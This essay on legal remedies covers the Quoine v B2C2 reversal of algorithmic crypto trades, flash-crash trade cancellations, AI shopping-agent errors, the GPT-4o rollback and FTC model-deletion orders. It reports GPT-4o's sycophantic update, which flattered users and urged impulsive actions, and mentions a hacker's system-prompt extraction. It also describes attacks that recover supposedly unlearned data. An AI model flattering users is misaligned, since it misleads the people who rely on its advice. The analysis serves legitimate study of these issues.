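Quoine ran an exchange where customers could trade bitcoin for ether, another cryptocurrency. It also traded there as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program, which copied prices from other exchanges, did about 98% of the market making. B2C2, a much smaller market maker, also relied on a program.

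Several failures then followed one another:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several systems but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade bitcoin for ether. Nobody noticed, because the program's error alerts were off.
2. Over the next six days, traders used up the existing orders. By late evening on 19 April, hardly any were left.
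3. Quoine's platform used the remaining orders to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita. At those prices they seemed unable to repay their loans, so the platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.
4. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. There were now too few, so it used a fallback price that its programmer had typed in earlier, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04.

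B2C2 sold 309.25 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the going rate, and received 3,092.52 bitcoin. The trial judge counted seven trades, while the appeal judges counted 13. The platform did not check whether customers could pay, and it sold about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf when Pulsar had only about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had written most of its software, emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. Quoine took 3,084.79 bitcoin out of B2C2's account, according to the draft orders that both sides gave the Singapore International Commercial Court in 2019. That is exactly 0.25% less than B2C2 had received, and the difference was probably Quoine's fee.

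By then B2C2's program had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin, around 1,000, on nine other exchanges, and Quoine could not reverse those sales. B2C2 had made them relying on a balance that Quoine then removed. If it had to buy the bitcoin back for $20 more each than it sold them for, the reversal would have cost it $20,000 on top of its lost profit.

### Why the reversal broke the contract

Quoine's terms stated that once the exchange had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this sentence bound only its users, but both courts disagreed because the wording made no exception for the company.

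Quoine also pointed to a notice about the risks of cryptocurrency, which it had put on its website four weeks before the trades. One sentence in it said that Quoine could cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice had not changed the contract, since Quoine had never told users that it contained new terms. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, thought the sentence would otherwise have been clear enough to enforce. The majority on appeal doubted that it would have helped Quoine, because they read it as covering prices that Quoine's system had got wrong, and B2C2's program had quoted exactly the price it was meant to quote.

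A properly announced clause could have given Quoine the right to reverse the trades. Other exchanges had such a clause, but Quoine didn't add its own until September 2017, five months after the trades.

Quoine restored the accounts to their state before the trades, which it treated as the correct one. But in law the restoration was itself the wrongful act, so B2C2's rightful position was the one in which it kept the bitcoin. Pulsar and Tomita had a rightful position too, because they would not have bought ether at 250 times the going rate if Quoine had kept its program running. No division of the bitcoin could put both sides in their rightful positions. Quoine could do so by leaving the two customers' accounts as it had restored them and paying B2C2 damages from its own money. This also puts the loss on the company whose mistakes caused it, although the courts did not decide what Quoine owed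 Pulsar and Tomita.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a basic term and the other actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only ought to have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that party acted unconscionably.

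An earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, shows how this works between people. An employee accidentally changed the online price of a laser printer from $3,854 to $66. Before anyone corrected it, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of them sued when the seller refused to deliver, and they lost because they knew the price was an error.

In Quoine v B2C2, nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were over. Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Because such a program does only what its programmer set it to do, the Singapore International Commercial Court decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. The judge therefore asked what Boonen knew when he wrote his program.

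The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed, by four judges to one, and extended the period to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had heard about the fault on 18 April and left his program running to exploit it, that would have counted against B2C2. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

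Boonen explained that his program would stop if it had no price to work from. He first used a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. He knew that the program might offer ether at this price if the exchange ran out of orders, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would accept. The trial judge believed him and called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority saw no reason to overturn that finding. They thought Boonen's email the next morning supported it, since he would hardly have reported the breakdown so urgently if he had planned to profit from it.

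The majority also held that there was no mistake about a term of the contract. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, but the price was the one agreed through the two programs.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let the reversal stand. He objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have foreseen, when he wrote the program, that any trade at his price must result from a mistake. Courts normally judge a suspicious price against the market at the time. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, for example, the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the going rate.

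Mance proposed asking what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was easy here because Boonen's own email had called what happened a breakdown. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them does not mean accepting whatever they do when they malfunction. He thought it unconscionable to keep a benefit that one immediately recognises as the result of someone else's error.

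The majority found this approach artificial. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. A court that looked at the price afterwards would give them a right they had never agreed on.

Mance has the better argument when the price is 250 times too high, because cancelling such a trade would hardly make ordinary trading less certain. His test would be harder to apply if the price had been 50% too high, since reasonable traders might disagree about whether that was a mistake. He also relied on the fact that nobody had claimed a reversal would harm B2C2 or a third party. If the side favoured by the mistake had resold the goods at a loss, a court would have to decide whether the mistaken party should cover that loss before getting its property back.

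### Money instead of bitcoin

B2C2 asked for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. The order would have been restoration in kind, since it would have made Quoine put the bitcoin back. The Singapore International Commercial Court refused because bitcoin's price had risen so much that buying it would cause Quoine substantial hardship. At the lowest price on the day of the reversal, the trades were worth about $3.7 million to B2C2. When the court ruled in March 2019, bitcoin traded at around $3,900, so the same coins would have cost about $12 million.

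The judge also observed that B2C2 was a market maker, not an investor. It had started selling the coins within hours. Its rightful position in 2019 was therefore to have the money from selling the 3,085 bitcoin in 2017, plus whatever it would have earned with that money since, rather than the bitcoin themselves. An investor who would have kept the coins could make a better case for the higher figure.

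English courts have since faced the same problem. In *Southgate v Graham*, a borrower failed to return 115.69 ether. According to the judgment on the National Archives website, the first judge ordered damages rather than the return of the ether, based on its value at midday on 1 October 2019. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Clarification on specific performance and damages assessment in cryptocurrency loan dispute* (2024) reports that the High Court agreed damages were an adequate remedy, because cryptocurrency is not inherently special, but allowed the appeal over the valuation date. RPC's *Crypto damages quantification* explains that this date depends partly on whether the lender acted reasonably after the breach. For example, a lender who could have bought replacement coins cheaply may not be able to wait and claim the later price.

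B2C2 still had to establish how much Quoine owed. In September 2019 the Singapore International Commercial Court ordered Quoine to pay an interim sum of $4 million into court, to be held until further order. Quoine's terms limited its liability to the amount a user had paid for its services. If that clause was valid, B2C2 would have received very little despite winning the case. B2C2 argued that the clause was unenforceable under the law on unfair contract terms, and the judge left the question to the hearing on damages. No published ruling appears to have settled that question or the final amount.

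In 2020, the Singapore Court of Appeal removed one possible ground for compensation. The trial judge had held that Quoine kept the bitcoin on trust for B2C2, so cancelling the trades was also a breach of trust. The Court of Appeal disagreed because Quoine worked more like a bank, recording what it owed each customer without necessarily holding that many coins.

### When no programmer foresaw the choice

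Thorley expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". His reasoning is hard to apply to an AI agent based on a language model, because the model's developer did not choose what the agent would buy or at what price, and the user may have given the agent only a general instruction.

Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had typed in the price himself. That matters more than whether the program is deterministic. An operator can run a language model so that it gives the same output for the same input without anyone having chosen that output.

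Suppose a shop accidentally lists a $3,800 printer at $66. A company's AI agent, told to buy office equipment cheaply, writes in its working notes that the price must be an error and orders 40 printers before anyone corrects it. A human buyer who believed the price was an error would lose in court, as the buyers in *Digilandmall* did. But the model's developer has never heard of the shop and the company's manager is asleep, so neither knows about the error. If only their knowledge counts, the company can keep the printers, and firms would gain by leaving such purchases to software.

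The majority's approach covers part of this problem because it includes the knowledge of whoever runs the program, so a company that told its agent to look for pricing errors could not plead ignorance. In other cases, a court could treat the agent's notes as the company's knowledge, much as the law often does with what an employee knows. That would be unreliable, because a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted, and a company could use an agent that keeps no notes. Under Mance's test, the shop could cancel the order whatever the agent or its owner had been thinking, because any reasonable buyer would have recognised the error.

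### Cancelling share trades after the flash crash

Stock exchanges reduce such disputes by writing a power to cancel trades into their rules. They used it after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A few trades in well-known companies went through at a cent a share, and others at $100,000. Many of these prices were stub quotes. Market makers had to offer to buy and sell at all times, and some did so at placeholder prices they never expected anyone to accept. Boonen's price of 10 bitcoin served a similar purpose.

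That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. if the price was at least 60% away from the share's last price at or just before 2.40. The decision affected more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds.

The exchanges' rules already let them cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, so members knew that a trade at an absurd price might be cancelled. But the exchanges set the 60% limit only after the crash. For a share with a reference price of $40, they cancelled a sale at $15 and let one at $17 stand, although the second seller had lost $23 a share.

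Cancelling only some trades could also harm people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares at $1 and sold them at $38 once the price recovered. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, because the sale price was close to the reference price. The trader must now deliver 1,000 shares they do not own. If the price is $41 the next morning, they spend $41,000 to replace shares they sold for $38,000. Like B2C2, they acted on a completed trade before the exchange cancelled it.

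In their joint report on the crash, the two federal market regulators wrote that uncertainty about cancellations could make traders less willing to buy and sell during a crisis. In September 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved fixed thresholds for canceling trades. Exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from the reference price in an event affecting five to 20 stocks, and trades at least 30% away in a larger event. The commission banned stub quotes later that year.

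In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital sent a large number of unintended orders to the New York Stock Exchange. Applying the new limits, the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%. The other trades stood, even though Knight had plainly made a mistake, and the firm lost more than $440 million. Under the same limits, an exchange would have cancelled B2C2's trades, which were made at 250 times the reference price.

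### Returning what you received

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes a different approach, based on who made the error and whether they could have corrected it. It is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted. Section 10 protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent", a term that includes an ordinary shopping website. If the website gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, they can undo the transaction, provided that they:

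- promptly tell the other side about the error and that they did not intend the transaction;
- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other side asks;
- have not used it or benefited from it.

For example, a customer ordering an office chair might type 11 instead of 1 and receive 11 chairs. If the shop's website had no page for reviewing the order, she can send them back. She loses this right if she has sold two of them to a neighbour. The shop can protect itself by adding a review page, but it cannot remove the right in its terms and conditions.

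The three conditions protect the shop's goods, but section 10 does not provide for the shop's other losses. In the meantime, the shop may have paid to deliver 11 chairs, turned away another customer and ordered more stock. These losses are usually small for chairs, but would be much larger for something like bitcoin, which the other side may resell within minutes.

Section 10 would not have decided Quoine's case, even in the United States, because it protects individuals, not companies, and both sides had used programs. It also fits AI shopping agents badly. If the customer's own agent orders 11 chairs, she did not make the error herself in dealing with the shop's website. Section 10 then leaves the case to the general law of mistake and the parties' contract, which raises the same questions about knowledge as in Singapore. The official commentary anticipated programs that learn and operate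 autonomously but left courts to work out how the act should apply to them.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

People can now give AI agents their payment details and let them shop. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a flight to Sydney, Nova Scotia, for no more than $400, and the agent pays $1,400 for a flight to Sydney, Australia. The airline has sold a seat at its normal price. Someone bears a cost if the booking stands or if the airline cancels it too late to resell the seat.

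Federal law limits a US cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A cardholder who gave an agent the card number and told it to buy a flight will struggle to show that the agent's use of the card was unauthorised.

| What goes wrong | Likely position under US credit card rules | Who bears the loss at first |
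|---|---|---|
| A thief gets the card number from the agent and uses it | Unauthorised, so the cardholder owes at most $50 | The card issuer or the merchant |
| The merchant never delivers what the agent ordered | The cardholder can dispute the charge | The merchant |
| The agent buys the wrong thing within its limits | Probably authorised, and the merchant kept its promise | The cardholder |
| The agent ignores a spending limit | Uncertain, because the merchant may reasonably have believed that the agent had permission | Probably the cardholder |

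The rules for debit cards and bank transfers are similar. If customers give someone their card or access code, the rules generally do not protect them against that person until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. It is unsettled whether software counts as such a person.

Banks have begun to address AI agents in their terms of use. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* include a section headed "AI Agent or Agentic AI Notices", and ActuIA reported that the bank holds customers responsible for losses their agents cause. Customers cannot waive the federal protection against unauthorised transfers by contract, so such terms matter most for transactions that the law already treats as authorised, where the customer would probably have had to pay anyway.

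The traveller could try to recover the $1,400 from the agent's maker, but the maker's terms may well exclude the claim, and the new EU rules on defective products do not cover purely financial loss. A right to cancel without giving a reason is more useful, because nobody has to establish whose mistake it was. When someone books directly with an airline at least a week before departure, US rules require the airline to either hold the fare without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours. If the traveller checks the booking that evening, they can get the full $1,400 back and the airline still has time to sell the seat.

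EU consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days of delivery. If an AI agent orders a €300 coffee machine by mistake, the customer can send it back but normally pays the return postage, perhaps €12. The shop refunds the €300 plus the standard delivery charge of, say, €8, then inspects and repacks the machine. The customer and the shop both end up slightly worse off than if the agent had ordered nothing, even though the shop did what the agent asked.

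Card disputes can be harder on the merchant. If a cardholder reports an agent's mistake as fraud and the bank accepts the claim, the bank can take the payment back from the merchant, often with a fee. A merchant that has already sent the goods may lose them too. Its best defence is evidence that the customer authorised the purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to provide such evidence. Before an agent makes a purchase on its own, the user digitally signs conditions such as the kind of product and the highest price. If the airline could see a signed limit of $400, its system could refuse the $1,400 booking before anyone paid. If the airline accepted the booking anyway, it would find it hard to insist on keeping the money. A price limit alone would not stop the agent from buying a $390 ticket to the wrong city.

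## Restoring or deleting a model: GPT-4o and Everalbum

Unlike cancelling a trade, which changes the accounts of the parties to it, bringing back an earlier version of an AI model changes the answers that all its users get, and some of them may prefer the newer version. OpenAI has brought back GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, twice, first to replace an update that flattered users and later after users protested its removal. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used a harsher remedy when it made the photo company Everalbum delete its face recognition models because the company had trained them on customers' photos without permission.

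### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people through flattery and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Developers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before that account, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

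By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before every conversation. This was quick because it only meant editing text. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April, Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version again and paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

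OpenAI traces the fault to the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

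For example, suppose a frank answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 5.8. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins 7.0 to 6.5, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the launch did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated tests had good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, though some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The trial with users had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both measured whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, so they were unlikely to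 reveal that the model's answers pleased people too much.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals were clearly different from the ones it wanted. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. The company has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and will let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

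### What the rollback changed

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. Answering a question does not change them, and OpenAI stores users' conversations separately, so it could restore the old weights without deleting anything users had written. The restoration created no recovery gap like the one that left PocketOS without three months of bookings. But OpenAI gave up the rest of the update, which was supposed to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data.

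The separate storage also meant that the flattering replies stayed in people's chat histories. If a user reopened a conversation from that weekend, those replies would be in the restored model's context, and it might keep flattering the user. ChatGPT also has a memory that can carry information about a user from one conversation to another, and changing the weights does not alter it. OpenAI says that in some cases this memory makes sycophancy worse.

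Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from the weights and how much from the system prompt. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to suppress the flattery, so the two versions would differ even if the earlier one had not caused it.

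The rollback also could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. Suppose that on Saturday a man tells ChatGPT he wants to spend his £8,000 savings on a food van. The model calls the plan brilliant, and on Monday he buys the van. The previous version would have told him to find out about licences and pitches first, and he would have dropped the idea. He can resell the van for £5,000, which leaves him £3,000 below his rightful position, even after OpenAI restores the previous version on Tuesday.

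### Whether a model rollback is a remedy

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that is breaking an obligation must stop, which is called cessation, and must also make reparation for the injury it has caused. In these terms, OpenAI's rollback was cessation. It protected everyone who asked for advice from Tuesday onwards, and was probably worth more to them than any later compensation, but it repaired almost nothing for people who had already acted on the model's advice.

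The rollback did help two groups a little. Someone who had received bad advice but not yet followed it could ask again and get a better answer. Paying subscribers got back the product they were paying for after a few days with a worse one. OpenAI doesn't mention a refund for those days in either of its accounts, though it would have been too small for most subscribers to notice.

To repair more of the harm, OpenAI would have had to take compensating actions. It could have searched the weekend's conversations for advice about medicines, money or quitting a job, and written to the users who received it. Neither of its accounts describes doing anything like this. Software would have had to go through private conversations, though, and would have raised many false alarms. A notice inside ChatGPT, telling users that answers from those days might have been too agreeable, would have avoided both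 problems. OpenAI instead published its explanations on its website, where most of its 500 million users would never see them. If one user in 10,000 had acted on bad advice, that would be 50,000 people.

The man with the van would find it difficult to claim compensation, because he made his own decision and might have bought it whatever ChatGPT said. Courts normally have to guess what would have happened without the wrong, but part of this could be tested, because OpenAI had the previous version and could give it the man's exact question. A model's answers vary, so OpenAI would have to ask many times. If the old version urged caution in 70 of 100 attempts and the update in only 20, he would have good evidence that the update changed the advice he got. He would still need to persuade a judge that he would have listened. American courts are already considering what an AI company owes for its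 model's advice, in lawsuits over deaths that followed conversations with ChatGPT.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers complained that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). It brought the model back for subscribers only. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, known for its people-pleasing style.

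In April, OpenAI returned to the earlier version because it judged that version better for users. In August, it considered the new model an improvement, but users asked for the earlier one back. OpenAI (2026) later said it agreed because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

In Goodin's terms, the first reason is about means, which a newer model can also provide. A novelist who uses GPT-4o to suggest plots can learn to get similar suggestions from its successor, and a few months' notice removes most of the difficulty of switching. OpenAI said it had improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users adjust their warmth. For someone who valued the conversations with GPT-4o themselves, a different model with a friendly setting may be more like the cruise that Goodin imagines for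 the bereaved.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure probably understates how much people wanted it. If it is a share of all users, the total includes everyone on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% would be 200,000 people on a day when 200 million used ChatGPT.

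These users could not back up GPT-4o the way PocketOS could have backed up its database. Only OpenAI has the model's weights, so only OpenAI can bring it back. Developers kept access to it through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), so a user with technical skills could still reach it by connecting a simple chat program. Users of an open-weight model can keep a copy themselves because the developer publishes the weights, but the developer then can't take back a harmful version.

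The return of GPT-4o is hard to describe as a remedy in the legal sense. Companies often change and withdraw online products, and a monthly subscription does not normally give anyone a right to one particular model. But OpenAI had given subscribers no time to adapt, and restoring the model for six months gave them that time. This had little downside for anyone else, because OpenAI could run both models and nobody had to give up GPT-5.

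### Everalbum's photos

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In February 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the people in them, and it switched on face recognition for everyone. From May 2018 it asked users in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union for permission. It told other users that face recognition was off unless they enabled it, but according to the FTC's account of its complaint, this was untrue until at least April 2019.

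The company also took millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology. It sold the technology under the name Paravision to other businesses, including clients in security and air travel. When people closed their accounts, it kept the photos it had promised to delete.

Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines, which ran from the date the order was issued:

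- within 30 days, delete the photos and videos of people who had asked to close their accounts;
- within 90 days, delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly consented to them (an embedding is a list of numbers that describes a face);
- within 90 days, delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information.

Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a sworn statement. The FTC approved the final order on 6 May 2021, as Singer and Goodyear note in *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data*. By January 2022 the company, now called Paravision, had reported deleting the models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

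The order came closest to restoring the people who had closed their accounts. They had asked Everalbum to delete their photos, and it did so up to several years late. If Everalbum had not wronged the people whose photos trained the models, no face recognition product would have learned from their faces. Deleting the models put them in that position from 2021 onwards, but it could not undo four years of development and sales. The deletion terms also do not mention copies that Paravision's customers might already have had. None of the users received any money.

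The order may have been less damaging to Paravision than it looks. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the company said at the time of the settlement that its latest model used no data from Ever. If so, it was deleting older products and already had a replacement. It also kept its customers, its revenue and what its engineers had learned.

### Deletion orders after Everalbum

The FTC had first used this remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. After Everalbum it became a regular part of the agency's settlements. In a review for the law journal Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski lists five more:

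| Company | What the FTC objected to | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Weight Watchers (2022) | Collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' consent | $1.5 million |
| Ring (2023) | Letting staff view customers' home videos, and training algorithms on them | $5.8 million |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collecting schoolchildren's data without valid consent | $6 million, suspended because the company could not pay |
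| Rite Aid (2024) | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves | None |
| Avast (2024) | Selling the browsing data of people who used its privacy software | $16.5 million |

Rite Aid differs from the others because the FTC also objected to what the software did to shoppers. The pharmacy chain had to tell third parties that had received its data to delete their models too. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that the FTC was by then using two remedies under one name. One takes away a model that a company built with data it should not have used. The other resembles a product recall, which removes a dangerous product from the market even if its maker built it without doing anything wrong. A recall is cessation, like the GPT-4o rollback. It stops more shoppers from being accused but does nothing for someone a guard has already searched in front of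 their children.

The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. The terms the FTC lists only forbid OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting what they do with data. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw deletion as one of "the more extreme measures" and that a remedy had to solve the problem, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

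Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reported that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, and later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted every model trained on the photos. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models there had been or how long it had used them. It had the photos for more than eleven years, long enough to build, sell and replace several generations of face recognition models.

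### Removing data without deleting the model

Deleting a whole model is a blunt way to remove one group's photos. The cleanest alternative is to take the photos out of the training data and retrain from the beginning. This gives exactly the model the company would have had without them, but it is expensive. Tech Policy Press' *The Right to Be Forgotten Is Dead* calls retraining impractical for a single person's request, and for the largest models it would cost many millions of dollars each time.

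Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that reduces retraining in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a small model on each, and has the small models vote on every answer. With 20 equal parts, a request that affects one part requires repeating about 5% of the training. The developer also saves copies of each small model at intervals, so it can return to the last copy made before the unwanted data was used and retrain from there. This resembles Brown and Patterson's method of rewinding an email server and replaying what came after. The method would not have spared Everalbum much retraining, because photos from millions of users would have been in all 20 parts.

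Most work on large language models relies on approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights instead. Ordinary training reduces a model's error on each example, while unlearning does the reverse for the examples it should forget. One common version adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

error on the data to keep − λ × error on the data to forget

The number λ sets how strongly the procedure pushes towards forgetting. The model retains the unwanted data if λ is too small and gets worse at everything else if λ is too large. The procedure does not retrace the original training, because later training built on weights that the unwanted data had already changed. The lamp shop had a similar difficulty when it tried to subtract a false delivery after selling some of the stock.

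How close does an unlearned model have to be to one that never saw the data? In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020), Guo and colleagues gave a formal answer. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Let A(D) be the model that results from training on data D, let x be the data to remove, and let U be the unlearning procedure. For every set T of possible models, the standard requires:

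e^(−ε) ≤ P[U(A(D), D, x) is in T] ÷ P[A(D without x) is in T] ≤ e^ε

The number ε sets how much the two probabilities may differ, and at ε = 0 they must be identical. Suppose that 2% of models trained without Anna's photos would happen to recognise her face. If ε is 0.1, the unlearning procedure must produce a model that recognises her in between 1.8% and 2.2% of runs. If ε is 3, the upper limit is about 40%, so the guarantee is very weak.

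This applies *restitutio in integrum*, the legal principle of restoring things to their original state, to a model. *Machine Unlearning*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, makes the same connection. But restoring the model doesn't necessarily restore the victim. Even with ε at zero, Anna is in her rightful position only if nobody used the old model to identify her in the meantime.

It is also hard to show that a method meets the standard. Guo and colleagues proved this for their method on simple models, but nobody has a practical way to prove it for large neural networks. And because the standard describes what a procedure does over many runs, a regulator can't check it by examining a single model.

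### Whether unlearned material stays removed

Researchers therefore test large models by trying to recover the removed material, and in 2025 several succeeded. Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the models' weights, which developers often do to save memory. Models treated with unlearning methods designed to preserve their other abilities had, on average, 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. These methods change each weight so little that rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.46 to 0.48, rounding to one decimal place turns both into 0.5.

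A little further training can have the same effect, even when the new text does not contain the missing material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained a model that had unlearned the text of the Harry Potter books on general information about the series. It then reproduced passages from the books word for word. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues undid the leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of further training.

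Models that never saw the material resist relearning it much better. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text. This suggests that approximate unlearning mostly hides information, while leaving data out of training keeps it out of the weights.

These experiments mainly concern dangerous knowledge and book text in language models, so the figures may not apply to faces. The attacks that use further training also require access to the weights or to a service for adjusting them, so a company can reduce that risk by keeping its model to itself. But the company might still round the weights to cut costs and bring back a person's data by accident. On this evidence, an order to unlearn somebody's photos would protect them much less than an order to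 delete or retrain the model.

### The cost of deletion and who benefits

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, objects that deletion can be far out of proportion to the wrong. He calls the FTC's formula a "no bad bytes" rule because it requires deleting the whole model if any of the data was unlawful. If a company spent $50 million training a model on 10 billion images and had obtained 100,000 of them unlawfully, it would have to destroy the model, even though those images are 0.001% of the total and removing them might make no noticeable difference. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion was plausibly reasonable in the FTC's cases so far. He is more worried about private lawsuits, where the threat of losing its most valuable asset could force a company to pay a large settlement for a small wrong.

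Deleting a model may also harm people who did nothing wrong. A hospital that built a tool for reading scans on top of the model, for example, would have to start again. Lee makes this a central objection and adds that the actual wrongdoer may be a different company in the supply chain, which the deletion barely affects.

The usual reply is that a wrongdoer should not keep what it gained. In the 2021 *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra welcomed the order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and he criticised earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep technology improved with unlawfully obtained data. Without deletion, a company could pay a modest fine and keep earning from the model for years. A strictly proportional rule would not deter anyone either. In the example above, it would charge the company only $500, the unlawful images' share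 of the training cost.

Wilf-Townsend answers that the law already has a remedy for wrongful gains, disgorgement, which takes only the gain that the wrong caused. He would have judges ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the company was, who would be hurt by deletion and whether a milder remedy would work. Kaminski points out that the first question would bring back arguments about valuation, and that avoiding them is one of the attractions of deletion. The other three questions don't require a valuation, and they would probably have led to the same result for Everalbum, which had misled its users and was selling the product.

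Users would receive no money under either side's argument. Chopra regretted that Everalbum paid no penalty, but a penalty would have gone to the government. The FTC could not fine a company for a first offence of this kind. In April 2021, between the proposed and final versions of the Everalbum order, the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management* that the agency could not use one of its main powers to recover money for consumers. Wiley Connect's *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC* had suggested, while that case was pending, that the timing of the new remedy might not be a coincidence.

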